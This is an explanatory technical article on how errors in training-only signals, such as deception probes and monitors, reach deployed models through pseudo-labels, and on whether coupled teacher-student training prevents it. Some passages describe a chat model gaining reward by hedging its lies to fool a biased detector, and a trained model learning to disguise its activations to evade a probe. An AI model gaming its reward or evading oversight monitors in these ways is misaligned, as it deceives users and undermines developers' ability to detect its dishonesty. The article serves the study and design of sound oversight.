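# How errors in training-only signals such as probes and monitors pass to deployed models, and whether joint training prevents it

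## Training-only signals and the two ways to train with them

A training-only signal is information that a developer has about the training examples but that the model will not receive once deployed. Machine-learning researchers usually call it privileged information. The signal can improve the model only through what the model learns in training, and its errors can reach the model the same way.

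A lie detector for language models is one such signal. Companies commonly tune a chat model on judgments about which of two answers is better, and a fallible reviewer may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest answer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) studies a protocol in which a small classifier, called a probe, scores each answer for deception. The probe reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Answers that the probe scores as suspicious go to an expensive trusted reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one. The probe is used only while developers label data, so the deployed model has to be honest without it.

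We can define the terms using a simplified version of this case, in which the developer wants a model that judges from the text alone whether an answer is deceptive.

| Symbol | Term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | deployable input | the text of the conversation |
| W | training-only signal | the probe's score for the answer |
| Y | trusted labels | expert verdicts, available for a small share of the conversations |
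| g | teacher | a model that receives X and W and predicts Y |
| f | student | a model that receives only X, and the one that goes into use |
| g(X, W) | pseudo-label | the teacher's verdict on a conversation that no expert has reviewed |

The full protocol adds one more step, in which the text-only model serves as a reward model and its scores train the chat model that people use.

### Why a signal may stop at deployment

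A signal is usually limited to training because it is too expensive or too slow to obtain in deployment. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a program that classifies biopsy images during surgery. Past images come with a pathologist's written report, but surgeons can't wait for a new report during the operation. The paper's other examples use information from after the prediction is made. A hospital that wants to predict the result of an operation three weeks ahead has records of how earlier patients fared in the first and second weeks, but those records don't exist yet for a new patient.

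A firm may also be unable to run a probe because it lacks access to the model's activations. A firm that rents a model through an online interface normally gets only text back.

Sometimes a signal is training-only because the developer chooses to leave it out of the product. Probes, for example, can run in deployment at little expense, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the system, whereas its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers they were compared with. Google runs such probes in the public versions of Gemini to catch misuse. A developer might still keep a probe out of the product, for instance because users could search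 for inputs it fails to flag, or because its false alarms would interrupt too many honest answers.

### Probes, monitors and their error rates

The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The developer fits the weights on labelled examples and then picks a threshold, and the probe flags every answer that scores above it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. Some monitors are probes, and others are language models that read the text of a conversation or the actions of an AI agent.

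At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of a probe on Llama-3.3-70B so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. At that threshold, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

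Those figures may overstate how well a probe works in practice. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% scores a million answers. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A trusted reviewer can tell the correct alarms from the false ones, but a student model trained on the alarms as labels learns from more than ten false ones for every correct one.

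Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the *Telling FIBS* experiments on sabotage by AI agents, the best probes reached 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

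### Privileged information and the idea of SVM+

The theory of training-only signals predates its use on language models. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, proposed it as "learning using hidden information" in the afterword to a book reissued in 2006. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, then developed it as learning using privileged information. They started from human teaching, in which teachers give pupils right answers along with explanations and comparisons that the pupils later do without. In one of their experiments, summarised in *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), the task was to tell handwritten fives from eights in tiny images. The privileged information was an independent expert's poetic descriptions of the digits, turned into 21 numbers for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness.

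The first algorithm for this setting, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Real classes overlap, so an ordinary SVM gives each training example a slack, the amount by which it may violate the margin, which is zero for easy examples and large for hard ones.

Slacks are expensive to learn. With N weights and n examples, the SVM must estimate N + n quantities from n observations. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that this explains a large gap in the theory: the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, but only to 1/√n when it cannot. For the same order of guarantee, that is the difference between 320 examples and 100,000. If an oracle supplied the true slacks, the fast rate would return. No real teacher can do that, so SVM+ predicts the slacks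 from W:

```
minimise    ½‖w‖² + ½γ‖w*‖² + C · (sum of slacks)
subject to  Y · (w·X + b) ≥ 1 − slack
            slack = w*·W + b*,   slack ≥ 0
```

Here Y is +1 or −1, C sets how heavily slack is penalized, and γ limits how complicated the slack function can be. The algorithm learns the boundary (w, b) and the slack function (w\*, b\*) together, but only the boundary is kept after training. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, who brought the approach to computer vision, describe it in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) as learning which objects are easy and which are hard, and passing that on to the classifier. If a pathologist's report suggests that a sample is ambiguous, the boundary need not shift to fit it.

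SVM+ therefore uses W differently from a teacher that supplies labels. Every example already has a trusted label, and W affects only how much a misfit on that example counts. A misleading W can make the learner tolerate errors on the wrong examples, but it cannot introduce a false label. Gavrilov also notes that SVM+ can still reach the ordinary SVM solution, so with a small enough γ the learner can reject privileged information that does not suit the task.

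### Generalized distillation

Most later work used distillation instead, which originally meant training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. In *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (2015), Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues applied the same procedure to a teacher whose advantage is the extra information it receives rather than its size. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps.

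1. Fit a teacher that predicts Y from W.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels, after dividing its raw scores by a temperature T.
3. Fit a student on X to minimise (1 − a) × (error against the trusted labels) + a × (error against the soft labels), where the imitation weight a lies between 0 and 1.

A hard label names a class, such as "deceptive". A soft label gives a probability for each class. If the teacher's raw scores are 2 for "deceptive" and 0 for "honest", the soft label is 88% deceptive at temperature T = 1 and 62% at T = 4, while the hard label is "deceptive" at both. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a student should learn faster from soft labels because they carry more information per example, including the teacher's uncertainty. The imitation weight a offers some protection, since at a = 0 the teacher has no effect on the student. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' version, the teacher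 receives only W. Later versions, including those most relevant to inherited errors, give the teacher both X and W.

In simulations with 200 training examples, the benefit of distillation depended on how W related to X. When W was each example's exact distance from the true boundary, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 88% to 95%. When W was a clean copy of an input that the student saw only with random noise added, the teacher reached 90% accuracy. Distillation then raised the student's accuracy only from 68% to 70%, because the student could not recover anything in the clean copy from its noisy input.

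A probe's score looks more like the distance in the first simulation. For a model with fixed weights, the activations depend only on the text the model has processed, so the score is in principle a function of X whenever X includes all of that text. This is an inference from how probes work, and none of these simulations involved a probe. If it holds, a capable enough student could learn to reproduce the probe's score from text, including its mistakes.

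The size of the benefit is in dispute. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) repeated the distance simulation with more data. The student's lead over a model trained without W fell from 8 percentage points at 200 examples to 3 at 500, 1 at 1,000 and zero at 2,000. Provodin and colleagues also found no gain from current methods on four real datasets, from areas such as online retail and healthcare. They suspect that, where trusted labels are few, much of the reported improvement comes from the extra unlabelled examples rather than from W. Consistent with this, one of the original experiments found that distillation on 300 labelled photographs did not help the student, but soft labels for the full training set of 50,000 did. The case with many extra unlabelled examples is the relevant one for safety training,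 because expert verdicts on deception are scarce and unreviewed conversations are plentiful.

### Two-stage and joint training

Shi, Hagrass and Klusowski (2026), in *Coupled Training with Privileged Information and Unlabeled Data*, start from exactly that situation. They compare the standard recipe, two-stage training, with a joint method of their own. In outline:

```
TWO-STAGE TRAINING
  fit teacher g on (X, W) to predict the trusted labels Y
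  freeze g
  pseudo-labels = g(X, W) on the unlabelled examples
  fit student f on X to match Y and the pseudo-labels
  deploy f

JOINT TRAINING (coupled version)
  start with any g that fits Y well enough
  repeat until f and g settle:
      pseudo-labels = g(X, W) on the unlabelled examples
      fit student f on X to match Y and the pseudo-labels
      refit g to agree with f on the unlabelled examples,
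          while g still fits Y well enough
  deploy f
```

The two methods differ in the refitting step. In two-stage training the pseudo-labels are final, so the student cannot correct a bad one. In joint training the student's predictions, which rest partly on trusted labels, move the teacher's labels towards what can be predicted from X. The training is "joint" because the two models share a single objective, whether or not one optimiser updates both at every step.

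Joint training is a family of methods that includes SVM+. Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran their three steps in sequence, but note that the steps could also be combined into one joint optimisation. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026) describes both approaches in work on language-model reasoning, where some methods distil a fixed privileged teacher and others improve the privileged and deployable models together.

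### Three questions to ask of a signal

A noisy probe errs at random, misreading one honest answer but not another when nothing in the text distinguishes them. The student has no pattern to learn from these errors, so with enough examples they largely average out. Noise causes harm earlier, when the teacher learns from a few trusted labels and mistakes chance patterns in W for real ones. Shi and colleagues warn that the student can then end up worse than one trained on the trusted labels alone, which is called negative transfer.

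**Is it systematically wrong?** *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can be systematically wrong and still score perfectly on data like its training data. In a simple game, a language model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on ally conversations only, where the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so the labels could not determine which of the two a probe tracked. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both classified new ally conversations perfectly. On the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so the second ranked them almost exactly backwards. Labelled rival conversations would have exposed the problem, but more ally conversations would not have.

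The classical theory assumes that the model being trained cannot influence the training-only signal. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that, given the input X, the distribution of the signal W does not depend on the learner. A pathologist's report satisfies this assumption because it stays the same however the image classifier develops. A probe on the model being trained may not, because training changes the activations that the probe reads. Applying the assumption to probes is an inference, but Hollinsworth and colleagues already act on this concern. They use their lie detector only in the labelling step, partly to make it less likely that the model learns to disguise its activations.

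Joint training does not remove this problem. The refitting step is meant to let the student change the teacher's labels, but it leaves W unchanged. A model that shifts its own activations changes W. The guarantees for coupled training do not cover that case, because they assume that examples come from one fixed distribution of X, W and Y.

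## Which teacher errors reach the student in two-stage training

In two-stage training, the student learns to predict the teacher's pseudo-labels without access to the signal that shaped them. Two conversations can look identical to the student but have different pseudo-labels because the probe scored them differently. The student has to make the same prediction for both, and under the usual loss functions the best-fitting prediction is the average of the two labels. Teacher errors therefore reach the student unless they cancel out in these averages.

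### The averaging argument

Suppose the student trains on pseudo-labels with squared loss, and consider all the examples that share a deployable input x. The student's prediction f(x) is one number, and its expected loss on these examples splits into two parts:

```
E[(g(X,W) − f(x))² | X = x]  =  Var(g(X,W) | X = x)  +  (ḡ(x) − f(x))²

where  ḡ(x) = E[g(X,W) | X = x]
```

Here ḡ(x) is the teacher's average pseudo-label at x. The variance comes from W and doesn't depend on f, so the student's loss is smallest when f(x) = ḡ(x).

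To see what this does to errors, let g₀(x, w) be the true average of Y given both X and W, which is what a correct teacher would output. Let f₀(x) be the true average of Y given X alone, which is the best that any student can do. Averaging g₀ over W gives f₀, just as averaging a disease's frequency over men and women in the right proportions gives its frequency in the whole population. The student's error is therefore the average of the teacher's error:

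```
ḡ(x) − f₀(x)  =  E[g(X,W) − g₀(X,W) | X = x]
```

This quantity is the pseudo-label defect. The rest of the teacher's error averages to zero at every x. The mean squares of the two parts add up to the teacher's mean squared error, so the defect is never larger than the teacher's error and may be much smaller.

Trusted labels reduce the defect that reaches the student, but only a little when they are scarce. The equations in Shi and colleagues imply that a flexible student fitted jointly to n trusted labels and m pseudo-labels learns the weighted average (n/N)·f₀ + (m/N)·ḡ, where N = n + m. If 5% of the labels are trusted, 95% of the defect still reaches the student.

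The same argument holds for language models that learn to predict the next token. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) study a teacher that receives a maths problem and a reference solution, while the student receives only the problem. They train the student to minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. They prove that the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the reference solutions that could go with the same text. Some loss always remains if the teacher's choice of token depends on the hidden solution. The averaged probabilities are also at least as spread out as the teacher's typically are, so distillation can make a student less certain.

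A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will gain, because averaging discards useful information along with errors. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an extreme case where the task is to write T identical binary digits. The student initially chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, so for ten digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher receives the last digit of the student's attempt in advance and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student's earlier digits don't predict the last one. Averaged over the two possible last digits, the teacher's predictions at each position are fifty-fifty. The student already chooses digits with those odds, so distillation changes nothing.

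### A guarantee for finite data

The averaging argument assumes unlimited pseudo-labels and a student flexible enough to represent ḡ. Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, prove a version for finite data. For squared loss, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
‖f − f₀‖  ≤  (11 + 10σ)·r_N   +   3·‖ḡ − f₀‖   +   2·τ_N(δ)
              oracle risk         pseudo-label       chance
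                                  defect             fluctuations
```

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square gap between the student's predictions and the best predictions from X. The theorem assumes that all predictions lie between −1 and 1, and σ limits how far a trusted label can be from g₀.

The oracle risk r_N is roughly the error the student would have if all N examples had trusted labels. It depends on how flexible the student is, which Xia and Wainwright measure by how closely models near f₀ can fit N random plus and minus signs. For linear regression with d weights, r_N is about √(d/N), ignoring constants. With 100 weights, that gives 0.45 for 500 examples and 0.1 for 10,000. A developer who starts with 500 examples and pseudo-labels 9,500 more hopes to get this reduction.

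The defect term is the root-mean-square size of ḡ − f₀ over the pseudo-labelled examples. Adding pseudo-labels does not shrink it, because it depends on the teacher, which learned from only n trusted labels. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. It falls roughly as √(log(1/δ)/N) and is usually smaller than the oracle risk.

To prove the theorem, Xia and Wainwright follow the averaging argument and split the teacher's error into the defect and a remainder that averages to zero given X. Because the teacher was fitted on other examples, the remainder affects the student like ordinary label noise, and the oracle-risk term accounts for it. The theorem depends on the teacher only through ḡ, so the first stage can use any method. Even a teacher that reproduced every true label would have zero defect, although it would differ from g₀, which gives only probabilities.

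The theorem's constants are too large for numerical forecasts. With r_N = 0.1, the first term alone exceeds 1.1, while predictions range only from −1 to 1. The theorem is more useful for showing that pseudo-labelling can match full labelling only if n trusted labels are enough to bring the teacher's defect below r_N. That requires Y to be easier to predict from X and W together than from X alone.

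### Plain and hedged answers

A small example shows how a probe's error rates cause the defect. Suppose a student can tell only whether an answer is plain or hedged. The two kinds are equally common, and 20% of each are deceptive. The training-only signal W is a probe's flag. The probe flags 5% of honest answers of either kind, 90% of deceptive plain answers, and only 60% of deceptive hedged answers.

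If the developer uses the flags themselves as labels, the student learns how often the probe flags each kind:

```
plain:   0.20 × 0.90  +  0.80 × 0.05  =  0.22
hedged:  0.20 × 0.60  +  0.80 × 0.05  =  0.16
```

The student would give plain answers higher suspicion scores than hedged ones, although both are deceptive equally often. A chat model rewarded for low scores would then earn more reward by hedging its lies.

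A teacher that sees both the flag and the kind of answer can correct this, provided it is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the true frequencies. Among flagged answers, 82% of the plain ones and 75% of the hedged ones are deceptive. Among unflagged answers, the figures are 2.6% and 9.5%, because the probe misses more lies in hedged answers. When the student averages these scores, it recovers the right rate for both kinds:

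```
plain:   0.22 × 0.818  +  0.78 × 0.026  =  0.20
hedged:  0.16 × 0.750  +  0.84 × 0.095  =  0.20
```

The probe still misses 40% of the lies in hedged answers, but the teacher's scores allow for the lies it misses.

| Labels used to train the student | Learned rate, plain | Learned rate, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe flags | 22% | 16% |
| Calibrated scores from X and W | 20% | 20% |
| Calibrated scores from W alone | 22.2% | 17.8% |
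| Scores from X and W, cut at 0.5 | 22% | 16% |

The student inherits about 8% of the teacher's squared error. Used as labels, the teacher's raw flags have a root-mean-square error of 11.3 percentage points against the correct scores. The student inherits the defect, which makes scores 2 points too high for plain answers and 4 points too low for hedged ones, a root-mean-square error of 3.2 points.

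More data reduces the student's chance error but not the defect it inherits from the teacher. With 100 pseudo-labelled plain answers, chance typically moves the student's estimate of 22% by about 4 points, which hides the 2-point defect. With 10,000 answers, the chance error falls to 0.4 points, but the defect remains 2 points. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that random noise in a teacher's outputs raises a student's expected error in proportion to the noise variance. Students trained separately on such outputs also disagree more with each other. Random teacher errors are therefore harmless only when the student has enough examples to average them out.

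Errors that have nothing to do with X can still leave a defect if they don't average to zero. Suppose the probe caught 75% of lies in both kinds of answer. The raw flags would then teach the student a rate of 19% for each, one point too low. In general, a probe with the same error rates everywhere gives

```
learned rate  =  false positive rate
                 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate
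```

In the earlier example with one deceptive answer in a thousand, the learned rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the teacher's error rates are the same for every kind of answer, the student would still rank the kinds correctly, because the learned rate rises with the true rate, but if the error rates differ between kinds, the ranking can be wrong too.

### Using a flawed signal as an input

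The example suggests that a flawed signal should be an input to the teacher, not a label for the student. Xia and Wainwright recommend the same for noisy labels in general. If the true rate is f₀(x) and a noisy label W is flipped with probability h(x), a student that treats W as the truth is off by h(x)·(1 − 2f₀(x)) on average. With a true rate of 20% and a flip rate of 10%, the student learns a rate of 26%.

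In a simulation, 200 examples had trusted labels and 800 had only noisy ones. The flip rate varied with X and could reach 90%. When the student trained on the noisy labels directly, its error grew as flips became more common. When the noisy label was an input to a teacher that also saw X, the error stayed roughly constant, because the teacher could learn where the label was reliable. Even a label that is always wrong works well as an input, since the teacher can learn to reverse it.

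The teacher needs X as well as W. In the example, a teacher that sees only the flag must give every unflagged answer the same score, 6.2%, although the right scores are 2.6% for plain answers and 9.5% for hedged ones. Its scores are correct on average over all answers but wrong on average within each kind, and the student learns these errors. If W is unrelated to X, such a teacher's average score is the same for every x, so its labels are pure noise to the student. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about generalized distillation, which originally used a teacher that saw only W. On two of the paper's three public search-ranking datasets, that kind of teacher produced a worse student than training without a teacher, whereas a teacher that saw both X and W improved the student on all three.

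The student can still learn errors from a correct teacher if the developer rounds the teacher's scores. In the example, every flagged answer scores above 0.5 and every unflagged one below, so rounding turns the scores back into the raw flags and restores the 22% and 16%. Xia and Wainwright show the same effect in simulations with random forests. For software that accepts only yes-or-no labels, they suggest drawing each label at random, with the teacher's score as the probability of a "yes". A flagged plain answer would then be labeled "deceptive" 82% of the time. Drawing labels this way adds noise but doesn't change their average.

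Rounding matters less if the student only has to make yes-or-no decisions. With a threshold of one half, a student that learned 22% and 16% and a student that learned 20% would both classify both kinds of answer as honest. On data about heart-attack patients, Xia and Wainwright found slightly better accuracy with rounded labels. But the lost information matters when other systems use the score itself, for example as a reward or to rank answers for review.

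Soft labels are safe only with a loss function for which the same student best fits both the trusted labels and the correct teacher's scores. Xia and Wainwright call this requirement "loss compatibility."

```
argmin over f of E[L(f(X), Y)]  =  argmin over f of E[L(f(X), g₀(X,W))]
```

This condition holds for any loss whose best prediction depends only on the average label, because Y and g₀ have the same average given X. Such losses include squared loss and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

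Training the student with absolute error can introduce an error even when the teacher is correct, because absolute error is smallest at the median. Most plain answers and most hedged answers are honest, so the median trusted label is 0 for both. But the median of the correct teacher's scores is 2.6% for plain answers, most of which are unflagged, and 9.5% for hedged ones. A student trained with absolute error on the trusted labels would therefore score both kinds of answer 0, while one trained on the teacher's scores would rate hedged answers as nearly four times as suspicious as plain ones.

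Generalized distillation softens the scores with a temperature, which can also break the match. At a temperature of 4, the calibrated scores in the example move towards 50%. A student that fits the softened scores directly learns about 35% for plain answers and 40% for hedged ones, instead of 20% for both.

### How much a capable student can predict

The student in the example could distinguish only two kinds of answer, so it could not predict many of the probe's mistakes. A student that reads the whole text can learn much finer patterns. As explained earlier, that text can fully determine a probe's score on a fixed model. In that case there is nothing left to average over, so ḡ equals g and the student can in principle inherit every error the teacher makes.

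What the student learns depends on its capability. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, a student trained with squared loss learns the closest match to its target that its model class allows. A small student might reproduce only the broad difference between plain and hedged answers, while a larger one might learn the particular phrasings that fool the probe. This suggests that more capable students could inherit a larger share of a probe's errors, though none of the experiments described here tested that with a probe.

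*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies teachers and students that see the same kind of input, so averaging over W offers no protection. In the paper's illustrations, a neural network with 128 hidden units learned from teachers that were too crude for the task, including a network with 10 hidden units and a method that smoothed the data too heavily. The student tended to reproduce each teacher's distortions. For one family of smoothing methods, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove, in a case where the teacher's and student's training data come from different distributions, that a student matching a biased teacher can keep an error above a fixed level at any sample size, however the developer tunes the student.

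### Why few trusted labels cause harm

With unlimited data, a correct teacher and a compatible loss, the two-stage student learns f₀ without bias. This holds however noisy W is, because a correct teacher gives a weak signal little weight. But a real teacher has to learn how much weight to give W from the few trusted labels available.

Yang and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a linear model where W is independent of X, and Y is the sum of a part that depends on X, a part that depends on W, and noise. A model trained on the trusted labels alone treats the W part as extra noise and can average it over only n examples. In two-stage training, the teacher accounts for the W part, and the student then averages it over all N examples. The noise that W doesn't explain is still averaged over only the n trusted labels.

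When W is independent of X and averages to zero, the teacher's errors in weighting W cancel in the student's average, so the defect consists only of the teacher's errors in weighting X. But each extra weight the teacher estimates from the same n labels makes its weights on X less accurate. An irrelevant signal can therefore harm the student even though the student never receives it.

The formula that Yang and colleagues derive makes the size of this cost explicit. Let d be the number of weights on X, k the number of features in W, v the variance in Y that X leaves unexplained, and q the share of v that W explains. For a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, and leaving out a small remainder, the expected squared error in the student's weights is:

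```
trusted labels only:   d·v / (n − d − 1)

two-stage:             d·(1 − q)·v / (n − d − k − 1)   +   d·q·v / (N − d − 1)
```

A larger q moves more of the variance into the second term, where the large N makes it small. A larger k shrinks the denominator of the first term. Two-stage training helps when the first effect outweighs the second; otherwise, negative transfer occurs.

Xia and Wainwright demonstrate both outcomes with simulated data. In each case they used 1,000 examples, of which 100 had trusted labels. In their first model, the signal is a single number:

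```
Y = f₀(X) + s·W + (1 − s)·noise
```

W and the noise have the same variance σ², and s sets how useful W is. At s = 0, W is irrelevant, and at s = 1, X and W determine Y completely. Up to constants, the student's error is at most

```
σ·√(d/N)  +  σ·(1 − s)·√(d/n)
```

The first term is the oracle risk and the second is the defect. The deployable input had 56 features, made from combinations of five underlying variables. As s rose, the two-stage student's error fell steadily and approached that of a student trained on 1,000 trusted labels. The two-stage student never did worse than one trained on the 100 trusted labels alone, since one irrelevant number barely raises the teacher's error.

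Their second model adds 50 nuisance dimensions to W. The useful number is now U, and the teacher has no way of knowing in advance that the other 50 numbers, V, are not worth its attention:

```
Y = f₀(X) + s·U + (weighted sum of V) + (1 − s)·noise

error, up to constants:  σ·√(d/N)  +  σ·(1 − s)·( √(d/n) + (d + 50)/n )
```

This time X had 21 features. For s between 0 and about 0.4, the two-stage student did worse than one trained on the 100 trusted labels alone. Its 900 extra examples did not prevent this, because the teacher that labelled them had overfitted. At higher values of s the two-stage student did better, and it again approached the fully labelled result as s neared 1.

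We can apply the formula from Yang and colleagues to the same sizes, although its assumptions about X differ slightly from the simulation's. With n = 100, d = 21 and k = 51, a useless W nearly triples the student's expected squared error, because the formula's denominator falls from 78 to 27. W would have to explain about two thirds of the variance left by X for two-stage training to match training the student directly. If W had a single feature, it would have to explain less than 2%.

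If V is useless, two thirds of the variance corresponds to an s of about 0.6, higher than the 0.4 in the simulation. The formula gives about 0.4 if we hold the error of labelled-only training fixed at its value for s = 0. Xia and Wainwright's analysis treats the noise left by X as constant in this way, but in their first model the variance of that noise is only half as large at s = 0.5 as at either end of the range of s. W may therefore do harm over a wider range than the simulation suggests.

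For a developer using probes, this is a reason to give the teacher the probe's score instead of the raw activations. A score is one number, while a single layer of a large language model can have thousands of activations. An ordinary linear teacher trained on a few hundred expert verdicts could not reliably estimate that many weights. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, would reduce the problem, but the teacher would still have to find the useful directions from the same few verdicts. The probe has already used its own training data to find them. This recommendation is inferred from the linear theory and assumes that the score keeps most of the useful information in the activations.

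Giving the teacher a more predictive signal can make the student worse. Yang and colleagues simulated a signal with ten features of decreasing strength and found that the student did best when the teacher received only some of them, because the weakest features explained too little to justify estimating their weights. In Amazon's search data, they found that a teacher given information on whether shoppers had added a product to the basket predicted purchases better than one given only clicks, but its student was slightly worse.

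### When the trusted labels are not representative

These results all assume that the trusted labels are a random sample of the examples the teacher will label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) relaxes this assumption for a strong student that learns from a weaker teacher, with no training-only signal, on data with a majority and a minority group. The paper's theory shows that if the minority's share is the same in the labelled and pseudo-labelled data, the student always outperforms its teacher given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform its teacher even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference between the shares grows.

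The plain-and-hedged example shows how this could affect a probe. Suppose 90% of the trusted labels are for plain answers, although the two kinds are equally common in the unlabelled data. A teacher whose only input is the flag would be calibrated for the wrong mixture, and its student would learn 20.5% for plain answers and 15.8% for hedged ones. The error for hedged answers would nearly double, from 2.2 points to 4.2. A teacher that also takes the kind of answer as input avoids this if it has enough trusted labels for each kind.

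A more serious problem arises when the signal determines which examples receive trusted labels. In the lie-detector protocol, the trusted expert reviews only the answers that the probe flags. Without expert verdicts on unflagged answers, a teacher cannot learn that 9.5% of the unflagged hedged answers are deceptive. If the developer assumed that every unflagged answer was honest, the student would learn deception rates of 18% for plain answers and 12% for hedged ones. Xia and Wainwright suspect that their guarantee extends to cases where the choice of labelled examples depends only on X and W, but they have not proved it. Even if it does, the teacher would need some verdicts on unflagged answers, so the developer would have to send the expert a random sample of those answers.

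A developer can also use trusted labels to measure the defect directly. Within any group of answers that the student can distinguish, the defect is the average difference between the pseudo-labels and the true labels. In the example, detecting the 4-point defect in the raw flags at two standard errors would take about 300 expert verdicts on hedged answers, and detecting the 2-point defect would take about 600 on plain answers. The developer must also think to compare plain with hedged answers, and a student that reads the full text may respond to differences that nobody has thought to check.

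Xia and Wainwright suggest holding back some trusted labels to estimate the teacher's error before using its pseudo-labels, but they leave a systematic procedure to future work. The teacher's overall accuracy on those labels would not be enough, because it doesn't separate errors that average out from errors that don't. A more direct test compares the two-stage student with a student trained only on trusted labels, using labels held out from both. That comparison can detect negative transfer, but it only helps the developer decide whether to use the pseudo-labels, whereas coupled training is meant to adjust the teacher that produces them.

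## How coupled training works and what has been proved about it

Unlike two-stage training, coupled training refits the teacher to the student's predictions. The coupling weight λ sets how far the teacher can move, and most of what Shi and colleagues prove is about how λ affects the student.

### The two alternating steps

Besides the n trusted labels and m unlabelled examples, the algorithm needs a limit, ν, on the teacher's average error on the trusted labels, which the developer chooses. The algorithm starts from any teacher within that limit and repeats two steps until the models stop changing:

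1. Fit the student f to the n trusted labels and to the teacher's current pseudo-labels on the other m examples, with every example counting equally.
2. Refit the teacher g so that its predictions on the m unlabelled examples are as close as possible to the student's, while its average error on the trusted labels stays at or below ν.

Many teachers may fit the trusted labels well enough, and the refit picks the one whose predictions are closest to what the student already predicts from X. W then affects the pseudo-labels only as much as is needed to fit the trusted labels.

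With squared loss, both steps minimise the same objective, so its value never rises. If the model classes are also convex, meaning that the average of any two models in a class is also in that class, any solution the algorithm converges to is a global optimum under standard conditions. Classes of linear models with a fixed set of features are convex, but those of neural networks and random forests generally aren't.

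The idea has a precedent in co-regularized least squares, a 2005 method that trains two predictors on different views of the same data and rewards them for agreeing on unlabelled examples. Shi and colleagues' version is asymmetric. Only the student is deployed, and the teacher sees both X and W, so it can learn that a signal means different things for different inputs.

### The objective and the role of λ

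The theory replaces the limit ν with a penalty, which gives an objective with three terms:

```
minimise over f and g:

    sum over trusted labels of       (Y − f(X))²         student fits the labels
  + sum over unlabelled examples of  (g(X,W) − f(X))²    teacher and student agree
  + λ · sum over trusted labels of   (Y − g(X,W))²       teacher fits the labels
```

A larger λ corresponds to a stricter limit ν. Both models share this objective. For linear models, solving a single system of equations gives f and g together, while for tree ensembles, training alternates between f and g.

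When the teacher's class includes every possible student, as it does if the teacher sees X and can ignore W, the teacher can copy the student with almost no penalty as λ approaches zero. The agreement term then vanishes, and training produces the same student as the trusted labels alone would. As λ grows without limit, the teacher has to fit the trusted labels as closely as it can, which gives two-stage training.

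We can see what happens between these extremes by writing the teacher as the student plus a correction, g = f + h. With the student held fixed, the refit chooses the correction that minimises

```
λ · sum over trusted labels of (Y − f(X) − h(X,W))²  +  sum over unlabelled examples of h(X,W)²
```

Training fits the correction to the student's remaining errors on the trusted labels and penalizes its size on the unlabelled examples. This penalty is a form of regularization, and it addresses the failure described in the previous section, where a teacher estimated 51 weights on W from 100 trusted labels and fitted chance patterns. Two-stage training with an unregularized teacher has no such penalty. But the penalty in coupled training is just as large for a correct adjustment as for a mistaken one of the same size.

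The objective also limits how far W can pull the student away from the trusted labels. The teacher could always copy the student, which would keep the sum of the second and third terms to at most λ times the student's squared error on those labels. The coupled student's squared error on the trusted labels is therefore at most (1 + λ) times the lowest error that any student in its class can achieve, or twice that error at λ = 1. This bound applies to training error and guarantees little about new examples when labels are few.

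By a similar argument, Shi and colleagues show that the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher on m unlabelled examples is at most λn/m times the student's mean squared error on n trusted labels. With 200 trusted labels, 10,000 unlabelled examples and λ = 1, the disagreement is at most 2% of that error.

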